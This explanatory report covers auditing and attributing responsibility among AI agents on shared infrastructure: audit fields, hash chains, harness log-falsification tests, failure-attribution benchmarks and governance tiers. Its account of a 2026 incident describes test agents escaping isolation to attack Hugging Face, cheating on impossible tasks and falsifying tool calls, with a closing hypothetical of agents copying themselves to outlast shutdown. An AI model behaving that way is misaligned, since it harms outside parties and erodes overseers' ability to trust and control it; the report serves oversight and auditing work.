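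Lyu and colleagues also overstate their case when they write that no stronger model would have avoided the canary error. The repair agent's final check listed the new canary, but the agent decided the canary was outside its task. A more careful agent could have looked at the version and corrected it. Still, a company would be relying on every agent to check this after every task, and another change could arrive just after the check.

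CoAgent shows a more promising use for an agent's judgement. The software detects the conflict, keeps the order and can undo a change, while the agent decides whether its own plan still makes sense. Even a cheap model usually decided correctly. An agent that ignores a notice can still ruin its own work, but cannot change the order or skip the wait before a payment.

Agents could also negotiate before they start, when a disagreement wastes only a few messages. The deployment agent could ask the cost-cutting agent to leave ten servers alone until 04:00, and a lease could then enforce the agreement. If they can't agree, the system needs a priority set by someone with authority over both teams. Without one, a lock goes to whichever agent asks first, which may be the cost-cutting agent.

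## Recording who acted and under what authority

A lock disappears when its holder releases it, so an engineer can't use it the next morning to find out who changed the server settings overnight. She needs an audit record, a stored entry that identifies the change, the agent that made it, the person the agent acted for, and the permission it used.

The lost update on the example cluster makes a good test of such a record. When the cost-cutting agent lowered the number of search servers at 02:04, its outdated copy of the file also undid the deployment agent's change to checkout. Suppose the finance director had given the job to a budget agent, which handed it to the cost-cutting agent. A full record of the cost-cutting agent's change might look like this:

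```
{
  "time":       "02:04:11",
  "agent":      "cost-cutting-agent-07",
  "acting_for": "finance-director",
  "handoffs":   ["finance-director", "budget-agent",
                 "cost-cutting-agent-07"],
  "permission": "edit-server-counts",
  "version":    12,
  "resource":   "server-settings",
  "before":     { "checkout": 20, "search": 8 },
  "after":      { "checkout": 10, "search": 6 },
  "decision":   "allowed"
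}
```

The cost-cutting agent meant to change one number but accidentally changed two. The "before" and "after" fields reveal this only if the cluster fills them in. The agent's copy of the file had checkout at 10, so a log written by the agent would show checkout unchanged.

| Missing field | What nobody can then establish |
|---|---|
| Agent | Which program made the change, and which one to stop |
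| Person | Who has to answer for the change |
| Handoffs | Which agents passed the job on, and so where to look for a limit that got lost |
| Permission | Which rule allowed the change, and so which rule to fix |
| Permission version | Whether the rule allowed the change at 02:04 or somebody widened it later |
| State before | What the change overwrote, and how to restore it |
| State after | What the change did, as opposed to what the agent meant to do |
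| Decision | Whether the reference monitor allowed the request or the change went around it |
| Time | Whether the change came before or after the deployment agent's, and whether a release was under way |

Adding more log entries doesn't make up for a missing field. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Auditable Agents* for rules that software can check. If a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, the verdict on that rule is "undecidable" rather than "comply" or "violate". For example, a rule against removing servers during a release depends on the time. If a company's log entries don't include times, it can't tell whether any agent broke the rule, no matter how many entries it has.

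Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that ran logs from existing agent runs through an automatic rule checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. When a rule depended on earlier events, the checker could therefore only flag risky types of action.

The record should also include refused attempts. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's first email, and a person approves a modified version. An auditor who sees only the email that went out cannot tell whether the approval was ordinary or came after the agent kept rewording its request to get around the policy.

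### How a hash chain exposes later edits

A record is weak evidence if somebody can quietly change it afterwards. A hash function helps by turning a text of any length into a short code. Changing even one letter of the text gives a different code, and nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same one. In a hash chain, each entry also contains the code of the entry before it, so the code of entry i is

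cᵢ = H(entryᵢ, cᵢ₋₁)

Three entries from the cluster's log might form the following chain. The codes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Code of the previous entry, stored here | Code of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:03, deployment agent raises checkout to 20 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 02:04, cost-cutting agent sets checkout to 10 and search to 6 | 7c1e | b92a |
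| 3 | 02:20, repair agent restarts server 12 | b92a | 41d6 |

Suppose somebody on the finance team later edits entry 2 so that it blames the deployment agent. When an auditor recalculates entry 2's code, the result is e05f, but entry 3 still contains b92a. The mismatch shows that someone has changed the log. To hide the edit, the editor would have to put e05f into entry 3, which would change entry 3's code, and then update every later entry in the same way.

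Someone who controls the whole log can rewrite the chain. A checkpoint, which is a copy of a recent code that another party holds, protects against this. If the release team received the code 41d6 at 02:20, a rewritten chain will end in a different code and the team can prove it. The last entry needs this protection most, because no later entry contains its code.

The chain cannot reveal an action that nobody recorded. Suppose the cost-cutting agent also stopped ten servers at 02:10 through a web console that writes no log entries. Entry 3 still follows entry 2, and every code matches. Deleting an entry from the middle of the log would break the chain, but here there was no entry to delete. Auditors therefore treat integrity (nobody has changed the entries) separately from completeness (every action has an entry).

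### Logs that the agent's own software writes

The software that runs an agent, often called its harness, carries out the model's tool calls and usually writes the log as well. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain makes such a log trustworthy. They added a chain to the log of the coding harness aider and had the harness write false logs in 28 runs. In 14 runs, the log omitted a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it contained a sentence the model never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs because it covered whatever the harness wrote, true or false.

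A second log, which Dai and colleagues call a ledger, exposed all 28. A separate process writes the ledger at two points that the harness cannot avoid. It copies every request and reply at the connection to the model, and it records every program that starts and every file that changes on the machine where the agent works. Software then compares the ledger with the harness's log. Anything found only in the ledger was omitted from the log, and anything found only in the log was fabricated or altered.

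This was the easiest test, since Dai and colleagues knew in advance what was false. In a harder one, they fixed the comparison rules before the runs and had the software read one log at a time. It caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs. In an earlier test, the software caught 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 clean logs under the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand. After they extended the list of text that a harness may legitimately add, it flagged only one clean log. A company would probably have to make similar adjustments for each harness it uses.

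Logs also lose content without anyone falsifying them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, the harness rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection, so the log shows no sign of a gap. With one model, replies went missing for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs. Across 365 unaltered logs from five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

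Dai and colleagues also had language models inspect the code of sixteen agent frameworks. Two models from different companies both found that none of the frameworks keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself, but people did not check this particular result.

The ledger has to cover both the model's traffic and the machine's own record of how programs end. In one experiment, the harness wrote a false test result in its log and gave the model the same result, so the copy of the model's traffic also contained it. The machine's record of how the test program ended exposed all 11 cases. An operator who controls the ledger could still rewrite it, so Dai and colleagues compared it with the copies kept by the model's provider. All 708 model calls matched.

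These runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, each in its own sandbox. On a shared cluster, the ledger would also contain changes by other agents, engineers and ordinary automation. The comparison would then require matching each change to the right agent's log, and shared accounts would make that difficult.

### What a log can prove

The limit that the 28 runs demonstrated also has a proof. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, starts from statements that companies make about their agents, such as "a person approves every external email". Before anyone can check such a claim, it has to specify four things:

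1. the policy and its version
2. the actions and the period it covers
3. the records that would settle it, and who writes each one
4. the rule for reaching a verdict

The verdict is then "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable".

Suppose the example company claims that the finance director approved every server shutdown by the cost-cutting agent in March. An auditor has only the agent's log, which lists two shutdowns, both with approval. Two histories fit that log. In the first, the agent made only those two shutdowns. In the second, it made a third without approval and did not log it. Writing R(w) for the records that history w leaves behind, the situation is

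R(w₁) = R(w₂), but the claim is true in w₁ and false in w₂

The two histories leave identical records, so a method that always gives the same verdict for the same records would be wrong in one of them if it returned either "supported" or "contradicted". A sound method must therefore return "undecidable". Signatures and hash chains don't change this, because the signed log is also the same in both histories.

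To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation. The cluster's own list of stopped servers could provide it, as long as the agent cannot edit the list or stop a server without it being recorded there. Contradicting the claim takes only one shutdown by the agent that no approval covers, provided the director's approvals are on record for the whole period. If the approval log is missing for the hour of the shutdown, the auditor cannot tell whether the director approved it.

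Zhao also distinguishes between kinds of approval. In a constructed example, a firm's agent emails a document after somebody clicks "confirm" in the agent's own chat window. The firm's policy requires an approval, stored by the login service, that names the recipient and the exact attachment. The login service has no such approval, so the email violates the policy even though the agent's log contains a confirmation. Similarly, a log entry from the cost-cutting agent stating that the director agreed would be weak evidence unless the company's login service had recorded which servers she agreed to stop. Even then, neither record would show what she understood when she clicked.

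The proof assumes that the agent's side may omit actions from its log but never invents them. Dai and colleagues' harness did invent content. Without the assumption, the agent's log would be no stronger as evidence, because even more histories would fit the same records, and findings of guilt based on an agent's own entry would be weaker. The second effect matters on a shared resource, where one agent may act under another's name, as agents did in Anthropic's backend experiment. Zhao has not yet tried the method on a working system.

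### Storing the record before the action

A company can close one route to missing records by refusing to carry out a change until its record is safely stored. The reference monitor that already checks permissions, such as the software in Muruaga's *Bounded Agents*, is a natural place to do this. On the cluster, it would work as follows:

1. The cost-cutting agent asks the monitor to change the server settings.
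2. The monitor checks the permission and writes an entry with the request, the decision and the current settings.
3. A log service on another machine confirms that it has stored the entry.
4. The monitor passes the request to the cluster.
5. The cluster reports the new settings, and the monitor adds them in a second entry.

If the monitor crashes between the third step and the fifth, the log contains a request without a result. An engineer then knows that a change may have happened and can check the cluster. If the monitor had written its only entry after the change, a crash between the change and the entry would have left no record of the change in the log.

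This design stops all changes when the log service fails. That may be right for payments but wrong for the repair agent, which may be needed most when other systems are down. The company could let the repair agent continue with a local log and mark those entries as less reliable. The design also covers only changes that pass through the monitor, so the cluster should refuse requests from anywhere else.

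Checking each action before it runs takes little time. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a program their group wrote to intercept and check an agent's tool calls. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model usually takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so a user would hardly notice. Aegis also produced signed, hash-chained records. But the measured time covers only intercepting the call, sending it to the checking service, classifying it and applying the policy. Waiting for a log service on another machine to confirm storage would add to the delay.

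Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. These results come from its developers, and Nian and colleagues call for independent tests.

They judge such systems by five criteria, and a system must meet all five before an audit can reach a defensible verdict. The examples in the table apply the criteria to the cluster.

| Criterion | Question for the auditor | How the cluster's log might fail |
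|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It notes an edit to the settings but not the new values |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It omits refusals, retries and approvals |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | It has no field for the release window |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It names the cost-cutting agent but not the budget agent or the director |
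| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | An administrator can edit it without leaving a trace |

Aegis only partly meets the fourth criterion, because it records the agent that made the call but not the full chain of handoffs before it. That chain is the information most likely to be disputed when several agents share a resource. The second criterion is also hard to assess when a log may be incomplete, because an auditor who finds no approval cannot tell whether nobody approved the action or nobody recorded the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase, but treat this as an open problem. They do not say how high a system must score on each criterion, and they have not carried out a full audit using all five.

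### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a recorder with more detailed log entries. Each entry lists the action the model proposed separately from the command that ran, and stores codes for the documents the agent had read and the software version it was running. If the work came from another agent, the entry also includes a pointer to the matching entry in that agent's log. An engineer could follow these pointers from the cost-cutting agent back to the budget agent. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because that reasoning changes between model versions and raises privacy concerns.

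The recorder protects its entries in three layers. First, it links them in a hash chain. Second, it groups every 100 entries into a batch and combines their codes in pairs until one remains. Someone can then prove that an entry belongs to the batch by supplying about seven other codes instead of all 100 entries. Third, it publishes a code for each batch on a public blockchain, a shared database that neither the operator nor its opponent in a dispute controls.

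Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with test logs at ten positions and counted how often each arrangement detected the tampering. In a fork, the operator keeps two versions of the log and shows each to different people.

| Tampering | Chain only | Chain and batches | With public codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
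| Forking the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Of the edits and deletions, the chain alone missed only those to the final entry. It could not detect forks, because each version of the log is consistent on its own. The complete scores don't cover actions that never reached the recorder, because Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. They suggest that special hardware could one day prove that the recording software was running unmodified, which would make the software harder to bypass.

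Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes, mostly on artificial workloads. Aegis took about 170 times as long, but it also called another service and decided whether to allow the action, so comparing the two times doesn't show which recorder is more efficient. Publishing codes for 100,000 events would cost an estimated $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. If the blockchain is unavailable, agents can continue to work and the recorder publishes the codes later. Until then, someone who takes over the machine could rewrite the corresponding entries.

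Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain sufficient for disputes inside one company if it is kept on storage that nobody can overwrite. The example company could therefore leave out the blockchain as long as its three teams accept the same log service.

The structured fields also made the records easier to search. In one staged incident, a text search for the safety check that had examined a command returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant. A search on the safety-rule field returned only that entry. The researchers wrote the queries and planted the incident themselves, so an investigator who doesn't know what to look for would probably do less well.

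### What companies say they can trace

Surveys suggest that few companies have records this good. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, surveyed 285 IT and security professionals in September and October 2025 and found that 28% of organisations could reliably trace their agents' actions in all environments. Strata Identity, which sells software for managing the identities of people and agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

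On its website, Strata Identity (2026) describes the 28% as able to trace actions "back to a human sponsor", but in the survey report, the figure includes tracing to "a human or system". A company that could trace the 02:04 change to its scheduling software but not to the finance director would therefore count towards the 28%. The share that can always find a responsible person may be lower.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports that another 46% of respondents could trace actions in some environments, 9% could not trace them at all, and 16% were unsure. Although 45% had software that follows a session from beginning to end, it evidently did not always cover every environment.

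In a larger survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*). An executive at the security company Illumio comments on the results in the article, so a vendor may have an interest in them too. The two surveys asked different people different questions about a year apart, so the rise from 28% to 49% is not evidence of progress.

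The same respondents answered a broader question much more favourably, with 84% saying they had visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems. The 35-point difference suggests that many people who feel well informed know of actions they couldn't audit. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, summarised by the trade site TechIntelPro, 68% reported high confidence in their view of their agents, yet 82% had discovered unknown agents in the past year. At least half of the respondents must therefore have been highly confident despite having made such a discovery.

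Self-reports, like an agent's own log, are a poor measure of completeness because a manager can't account for unrecorded actions they don't know about. This probably makes the figures too high, but a sponsor that sells a remedy benefits from questions that make the problem look large. The surveys are reasonable evidence that many security staff doubt their own records, but they don't measure what share of agents' actions anyone could trace. A company could estimate its own share by picking twenty recent changes from the cluster's own list and asking an engineer to trace each one to a person.

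Such a test might first check whether the engineer can tell an agent's change from a person's. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a survey, commissioned by the company Aembit, in which 68% of organisations could not clearly make this distinction.

### Volume, private data and too much to read

Storage is the smallest burden of keeping records if entries are short. At 512 bytes each, a million entries take up about half a gigabyte. Copies of everything that passes between a harness and its model take up more. In Dai and colleagues' main test, the ledger had to hold slightly more data than the logs it checked, but it took up 2.78 times as much space because two harnesses rewrote their whole log file at every step and the researchers kept each version.

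Private data is harder to handle because a record of a customer database before and after a change contains the customer's details, which anyone with access to the log can read. A company could store only a hash of the details, but a plain hash of a telephone number offers little protection, because someone can calculate the hashes of all possible numbers and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia suggest hashes that require a secret key for identifiers, and a separate encrypted or restricted store for text that investigators may need to read. They also point out that if an agent saves part of a conversation in its long-term memory, the company must keep the original for as long as the memory exists so that people can check where the memory came from.

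Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content of each event with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives only three keys. But the recorder derives these keys from one key for the whole batch, so a court that obtains the batch key can open everything in it. Also, if a customer asks the company to erase her data, destroying the key to one event is not enough, because anyone with the batch key can calculate it again. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not worked out how to combine detailed records with rules that require companies to keep as little personal data as possible.

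Even a complete and lawful log may be too long to read. In Xu and colleagues' office tasks, a three-level team of agents made about 90 tool calls per task. If a company ran 200 such tasks a day, a reviewer who spent ten seconds on each call would need 50 hours to read one day's log. Some companies have people approve actions in advance instead. In the survey that Strata paid for, 68% of respondents called human oversight essential or very important, but the Cloud Security Alliance describes it as a bottleneck and a short-term safeguard.

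Even careful readers can also miss alterations to the log itself. Dai and colleagues showed people and language models 115 original logs and 115 altered copies, one at a time. A majority of three human readers flagged 37% of the altered copies as altered, along with 10% of the originals. The model that best distinguished the two flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals, and it was no better at detecting large changes than small ones. Both people and models did much better at finding out what had gone wrong. A majority of five people identified the underlying fault in 11 of 14 tasks, and the models did so in 74% to 91% of runs.

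A company should therefore have software compare the agents' logs with the cluster's own record, and have people review the mismatches and the incidents that need explaining. This reduces how much people have to read only if false alarms are rare. Before Dai and colleagues extended their list of exceptions, their software would have sent about a third of the clean logs to a reviewer.

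## Finding the agent responsible after a failure

Even a complete and accurate log may not settle which agent was responsible, because the word can mean several things. Suppose server 31 stops at 02:10 on Thursday and takes the shop's checkout page with it. The log has four relevant entries:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | The finance director tells the budget agent to have idle servers stopped every night |
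| Thursday, 01:40 | The budget agent lists idle servers from last week's usage report, including server 31 |
| Thursday, 01:45 | The budget agent gives the list to the cost-cutting agent |
| Thursday, 02:10 | The cost-cutting agent stops server 31, which has run the checkout page since Tuesday |

The cost-cutting agent performed the last action, the budget agent caused the failure by using an old report, and the finance director authorised the work.

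At 02:11, the engineer mainly needs to know who acted last, so that she can stop the cost-cutting agent before it reaches the next server on the list. She can read this directly from the log. She can also trace the handoffs and permissions to the finance director, although the director authorised stopping idle servers and server 31 was busy. But no entry identifies the cause of the failure. To find it, someone has to work out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, and there may be more than one answer. The page would also have stayed up if the cost-cutting agent had checked the server's load first.

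### How a program picks an agent and a step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned this search for a cause into a task for software. They write Z(τ) = 1 if a run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Suppose agent i made a mistake at step t. Correcting it, and letting the later steps adjust, gives a new run τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾. The mistake is a decisive error if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0

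If a run has several decisive errors, only the earliest one counts. On the cluster, that is the budget agent's list at 01:40. This rule suits an engineer who wants to fix a problem at its source, but it leaves out the cost-cutting agent's missed chance to prevent the failure.

The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failures on questions that required agents to search the web or work with files. Of these, 126 come from systems that an algorithm built, each for a single question, and 58 come from Magentic-One, a team of five agents that people designed. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and step, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion, so some labels are probably still wrong.

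Zhang, Yin and colleagues had a language model read the logs in three ways:

- It read the whole log at once and named an agent and a step.
- It read one step at a time and stopped at the first one it judged to be a mistake.
- It decided which half of the log contained the mistake, then repeated this with that half until one step remained.

With GPT-4o, reading the whole log was best for finding the responsible agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Reading one step at a time was best for finding the decisive step, at 14.2%. These two figures are often cited together but come from different methods. Random guesses would have averaged about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step, so the models were much better than chance at finding the agent and barely better at finding the step. In the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

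### AgenTracer and later scores

Training might make a model better at finding the responsible agent, but labelling failures by hand is slow. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) produced more than 2,000 labelled failures automatically. For each failed run, a language model that knew the correct answer went through the steps in order, replaced one action at a time with a better one, and had the agents continue from there. The first replacement that led to success marked the decisive step. The researchers also corrupted single steps in successful runs, so if a run then failed, they already knew which step was to blame.

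They used these examples to train a small model, which received half its reward for naming the right agent and half for naming the right step. A guess d steps away earned e^(−d²/2) of the step reward, which is 61% for one step and 14% for two.

One weakness is that the model that wrote the replacements had the answer. It was meant to correct only the local mistake, but a replacement that revealed too much of the answer could make an early step look responsible for a failure it did not cause.

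In one example, agents gave the wrong answer when asked in which region a company sold the most infant formula. An untrained version of AgenTracer's model attributed the failure to an error by the coding agent at step 6. AgenTracer attributed it to the web agent, which had downloaded a file with the wrong date at step 2.

More recently, in *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) repeated the three reading methods on the same benchmark with the open model Qwen2.5-72B. They also tested their own method, which reads the log without knowing the correct answer. The table combines the published results for all 184 failures, weighting the two groups by size.

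| Method | Given the correct answer? | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | No | 24% | 14% |
| GPT-4o, whole log | No | 52% | 10% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | No | 28% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, whole log | No | 51% | 33% |
| AgenTracer, whole log | No | 64% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, one step at a time | Apparently | 51% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, by halves | Apparently | 42% | 34% |
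| Du and Chen's log reader | No | 41% | 32% |

AgenTracer found the right agent most often, but it was no better than Claude Sonnet 4 at finding the right step. Du and Chen's 2026 scores show no clear advance on either measure, but they come from Qwen2.5-72B, an older model, so they don't show what the strongest models of 2026 would achieve.

It is also unclear which way of reading a log is best. Du and Chen present their 51% as a reproduction of the original 53.5%, but GPT-4o achieved the 53.5% by reading the whole log, and Qwen2.5-72B found the right agent only 41% of the time when it read the log that way.

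Dai and colleagues found higher scores for newer models, but these scores are not comparable because the models had to say what went wrong in a coding run rather than which of several agents caused it. The models also overestimated the share of their citations that rested on more than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points.

### How Audita grades responsibility

A benchmark that accepts one agent per failure cannot represent shared blame. Du and Chen found that in 58.7% of the Who&When logs, an agent whose role was to check or direct the work stayed silent through the decisive error and was not the one labelled responsible. Their main system, Audita, can hold several agents responsible, but it needs a record built for the purpose. It works as follows:

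1. Each agent signs every message and lists the earlier messages it is acting on and the change it intends to make. A recorder seals the messages in a chain that exposes later edits.
2. After a failure, the operator defines the bad outcome, such as "the checkout page is down". Audita collects the verified messages that led to it.
3. It drops commands that had no effect on the outcome, such as an order to stop a server that was already off.
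4. It looks for the smallest sets of messages that made the difference and grades their authors.
5. It replays the events without those messages and reports a cause only if the harm disappears or becomes sufficiently less likely.
6. It checks whether each agent broke a duty that the company had registered for it beforehand.

The grade for a cause is

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

X is the set of messages that must change together to prevent the outcome, and W is the set of other messages that Audita has to hold fixed for the test. If two agents independently order server 31 to stop, it would still stop if one order were removed, so both orders belong to X and each agent gets a grade of ½. In the earlier example, removing either the budget agent's list or the cost-cutting agent's command would have kept the page up, so each agent gets a grade of 1. The grades measure involvement and need not add up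 to 1. An agent that should have sent a warning and didn't can also receive a grade.

Audita finds an agent culpable only if it was a cause of the failure and broke a duty. Suppose the budget agent had to use the current day's report and the cost-cutting agent was allowed to stop only servers on the list. The budget agent would be culpable and the cost-cutting agent merely involved. If the company had also required the cost-cutting agent to check each server's load, both would be culpable. When Du and Chen changed only the duties, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of incidents. A company that writes lenient duties for its own agents will therefore find them culpable less often.

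### The guarantee against false blame

Du and Chen prove that Audita never finds an agent culpable if the agent's own verified messages complied with its duties, even if other agents conspire against it. The conspirators can still make that agent a cause of the failure. For example, a malicious agent might do damage only when the repair agent sends a routine status message. In 600 simulated incidents, such attacks always gave the innocent agent a grade of 1 but never made it culpable.

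This guarantee assumes that nobody steals an agent's signing key, since Audita would treat the thief's messages as the agent's own. It also assumes that the company can replay the events exactly, which requires fixed models and software. If another company hosts the model, Audita can only repeat the run several times and estimate whether removing a message would have helped.

The assumption that agents influence one another only through recorded messages fits shared resources worst. On the cluster, one agent can affect another by overwriting a file, without sending it a message. Du and Chen tested the assumption by moving 31% of the agents' coordination outside the recorded messages. Audita then missed some responsibility (0.157 on its scale) but assigned none falsely.

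Protecting agents that follow the rules means some harm will have no culprit. An agent may perform every duty and still bring down the shop through an honest mistake. Du and Chen prove that where such mistakes are possible, no standard that relies only on the record can both clear every compliant agent and catch every harmful error.

In Du and Chen's first test, six agents solved school mathematics problems, with some faults inserted deliberately. Each method's error was the total difference between the grades it reported and the true grades. Without access to the correct answers, Audita had an error of 0.159, compared with 0.223 for the best rival method and 0.589 for a language model that named one culprit. However, Du and Chen calculated the true grades from the same definition of responsibility that Audita uses. By that definition, at least 95% of the failures had two responsible agents,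 so a method that names only one could not do well.

The second test used more than 1,000 simulated incidents in a robot facility, with structures drawn from 42 public accident reports. Audita's findings exactly matched the responsibility built into the simulations. In 300 accidents where nobody was at fault, Audita blamed no one, while the language models named a culprit every time, even though the prompt allowed "NONE" as an answer.

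Du and Chen have not tried Audita on physical robots or working company systems. Its calculation takes about a second for eight candidate causes, and the time doubles with each additional one, so 28 candidates would take about twelve days.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had meant to isolate them, but they exchanged messages on an improvised board. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They published their findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

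OpenAI gave the investigators about 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them fragments of files. It also eventually gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning. The first 285 or so transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then searched its test runs for agents that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, which fits the investigators' figure of roughly 1,200 agents.

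To check whether this set was complete, Wijk and colleagues had AI agents trace 100 randomly chosen messages back to their authors. They found the exact action that wrote 93 and linked six more to an agent. The investigators concluded that the agents in the transcripts had produced well over 95% of the board's activity. Because some transcripts were incomplete, they captured only a little over 90% of that activity.

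The investigators then had OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol search every transcript for agents that had attacked Hugging Face or done something clearly meant to support the attack. It found about 700. This number is an estimate, because people checked only selected passages and the AI analysis contained errors that went unnoticed for some time. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model misled them. The total also doesn't distinguish between agents that helped briefly and those that directed others.

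Finding a single cause would have been harder still. One coordinating agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that originated with it. Other agents coordinated later stages. Many agents had also started looking for ways to cheat because the test had unintentionally given them impossible tasks. OpenAI had launched the agents, but their instructions did not permit the attack. Some agents may have treated assignments from other agents as instructions.

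The agents also had trouble identifying one another. Names on the board usually referred to one agent, but there were some mix-ups. On 13 July, 19 participants published keys for signing messages. The investigators believe the agent behind the scheme mainly wanted others to be able to verify who was telling them to stop or go ahead.

Wijk and colleagues could not establish that the records were fully intact. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had falsified. The falsifications they found were small tests, but they might have missed more skilful ones. They also could not rule out that agents had deleted messages from the board before OpenAI copied it. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from clues such as a displayed clock. In a check against known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about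 nine hours, which could make an effect appear to come before its cause.

They also never learned why many agents stopped at once early on 12 July. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how training had produced this behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation, including one into the role of training, could take weeks or months.

### Debugging, permissions and liability

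Current methods are accurate enough to provide leads for debugging. An engineer who receives a wrong suggestion loses some time, but she can test it if she can replay the run with the suggested step corrected. She may not need the exact step. When Zhang, Yin and colleagues accepted guesses within five steps of the right one, accuracy on Magentic-One's logs rose to 43%. Their three methods also correctly identified which Magentic-One agent made the most decisive errors overall. In tests by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, AgenTracer's diagnoses helped three agent systems improve their results by 4.8% to 14.2%.

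Withdrawing permissions requires more certainty. If a company automatically restricted the agent that AgenTracer named, it would restrict the wrong one about a third of the time and leave the responsible one free to continue. In an emergency, the company can suspend the agent that acted last, which requires only a reliable log. On the cluster, this would stop further shutdowns that night. But if the company permanently removed the cost-cutting agent's permission and changed nothing else, the budget agent would send its next outdated list to the agent that took over the job. A lasting change should wait until a person has reviewed the case or a replay has confirmed the cause.

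None of these methods is accurate enough to assign liability. A person or company facing a claim could object that the software is often wrong, that experts were unsure of many of the labels used to test it, and that language models identified a culprit even when there was none. A company could answer some of these objections with Audita's signed records, but only if it had installed Audita before the failure. Even a correct finding about an agent would not determine which person or organisation has to pay. The Hugging Face investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing credits and could still only estimate the number of participants. A court might need to know what one agent did and whether its transcript was genuine.

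## Seeing authority across organisations

The Hugging Face investigators could get their transcripts from one company, OpenAI, because it had launched all the agents they were studying. If three companies had launched them, each would have held part of the record and could have refused to share it.

Suppose the example company now rents its cluster jointly with a delivery firm and a payment firm, and each of the three runs an agent there. The payment firm's agent asks the delivery firm's agent to free some memory. The delivery firm's agent stops a server, which turns out to run the shop's checkout page. The shop's engineer can see that the server stopped, but the request that led to this is in the other two companies' logs.

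The delivery firm's agent did identify itself, with a token that names both the agent and the person it acts for. But the firm's login service signed the token, so the cluster can check the token only if it has the firm's key and a reason to trust the firm. Even if the signature is valid, the engineer can't tell from it whether the person named, a manager she has never heard of, is allowed to stop a server that the shop depends on.

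The three firms also have no common superior who could decide this for them.

### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute built their framework for the Australian government around this loss of reach. They sort deployments by the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents.

| Tier | Who governs the agents | Basis for trust | Who can apply controls |
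|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs all of them | The organisation knows each agent | That organisation |
| Federated | Several organisations, under rules they share | The shared framework vouches for participants | Each organisation for its own agents, and the framework for what passes between them |
| Open | No central authority | Verification, or none | Each organisation for its own agents, and otherwise only voluntary cooperation |

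The tier depends on where a company chooses to deploy its agents, not on how capable they are. A company can be wrong about its tier. For example, if it builds a service agent for human customers and a customer sends an agent instead, the system includes an agent that the company doesn't govern.

Authorisation gets harder at each tier. Inside one company, the main remedy is to check an agent's authority at each important action. Between companies, a withdrawal of authority may not reach the agent in time, and the two companies may interpret a term such as "authorise payment" differently. Once one company has acted on a commitment, the other can't undo it alone. In the open tier, an agent that could copy itself and pay for its own computing might keep running after its owner tried to stop it, and nobody could order every copy to be shut down.

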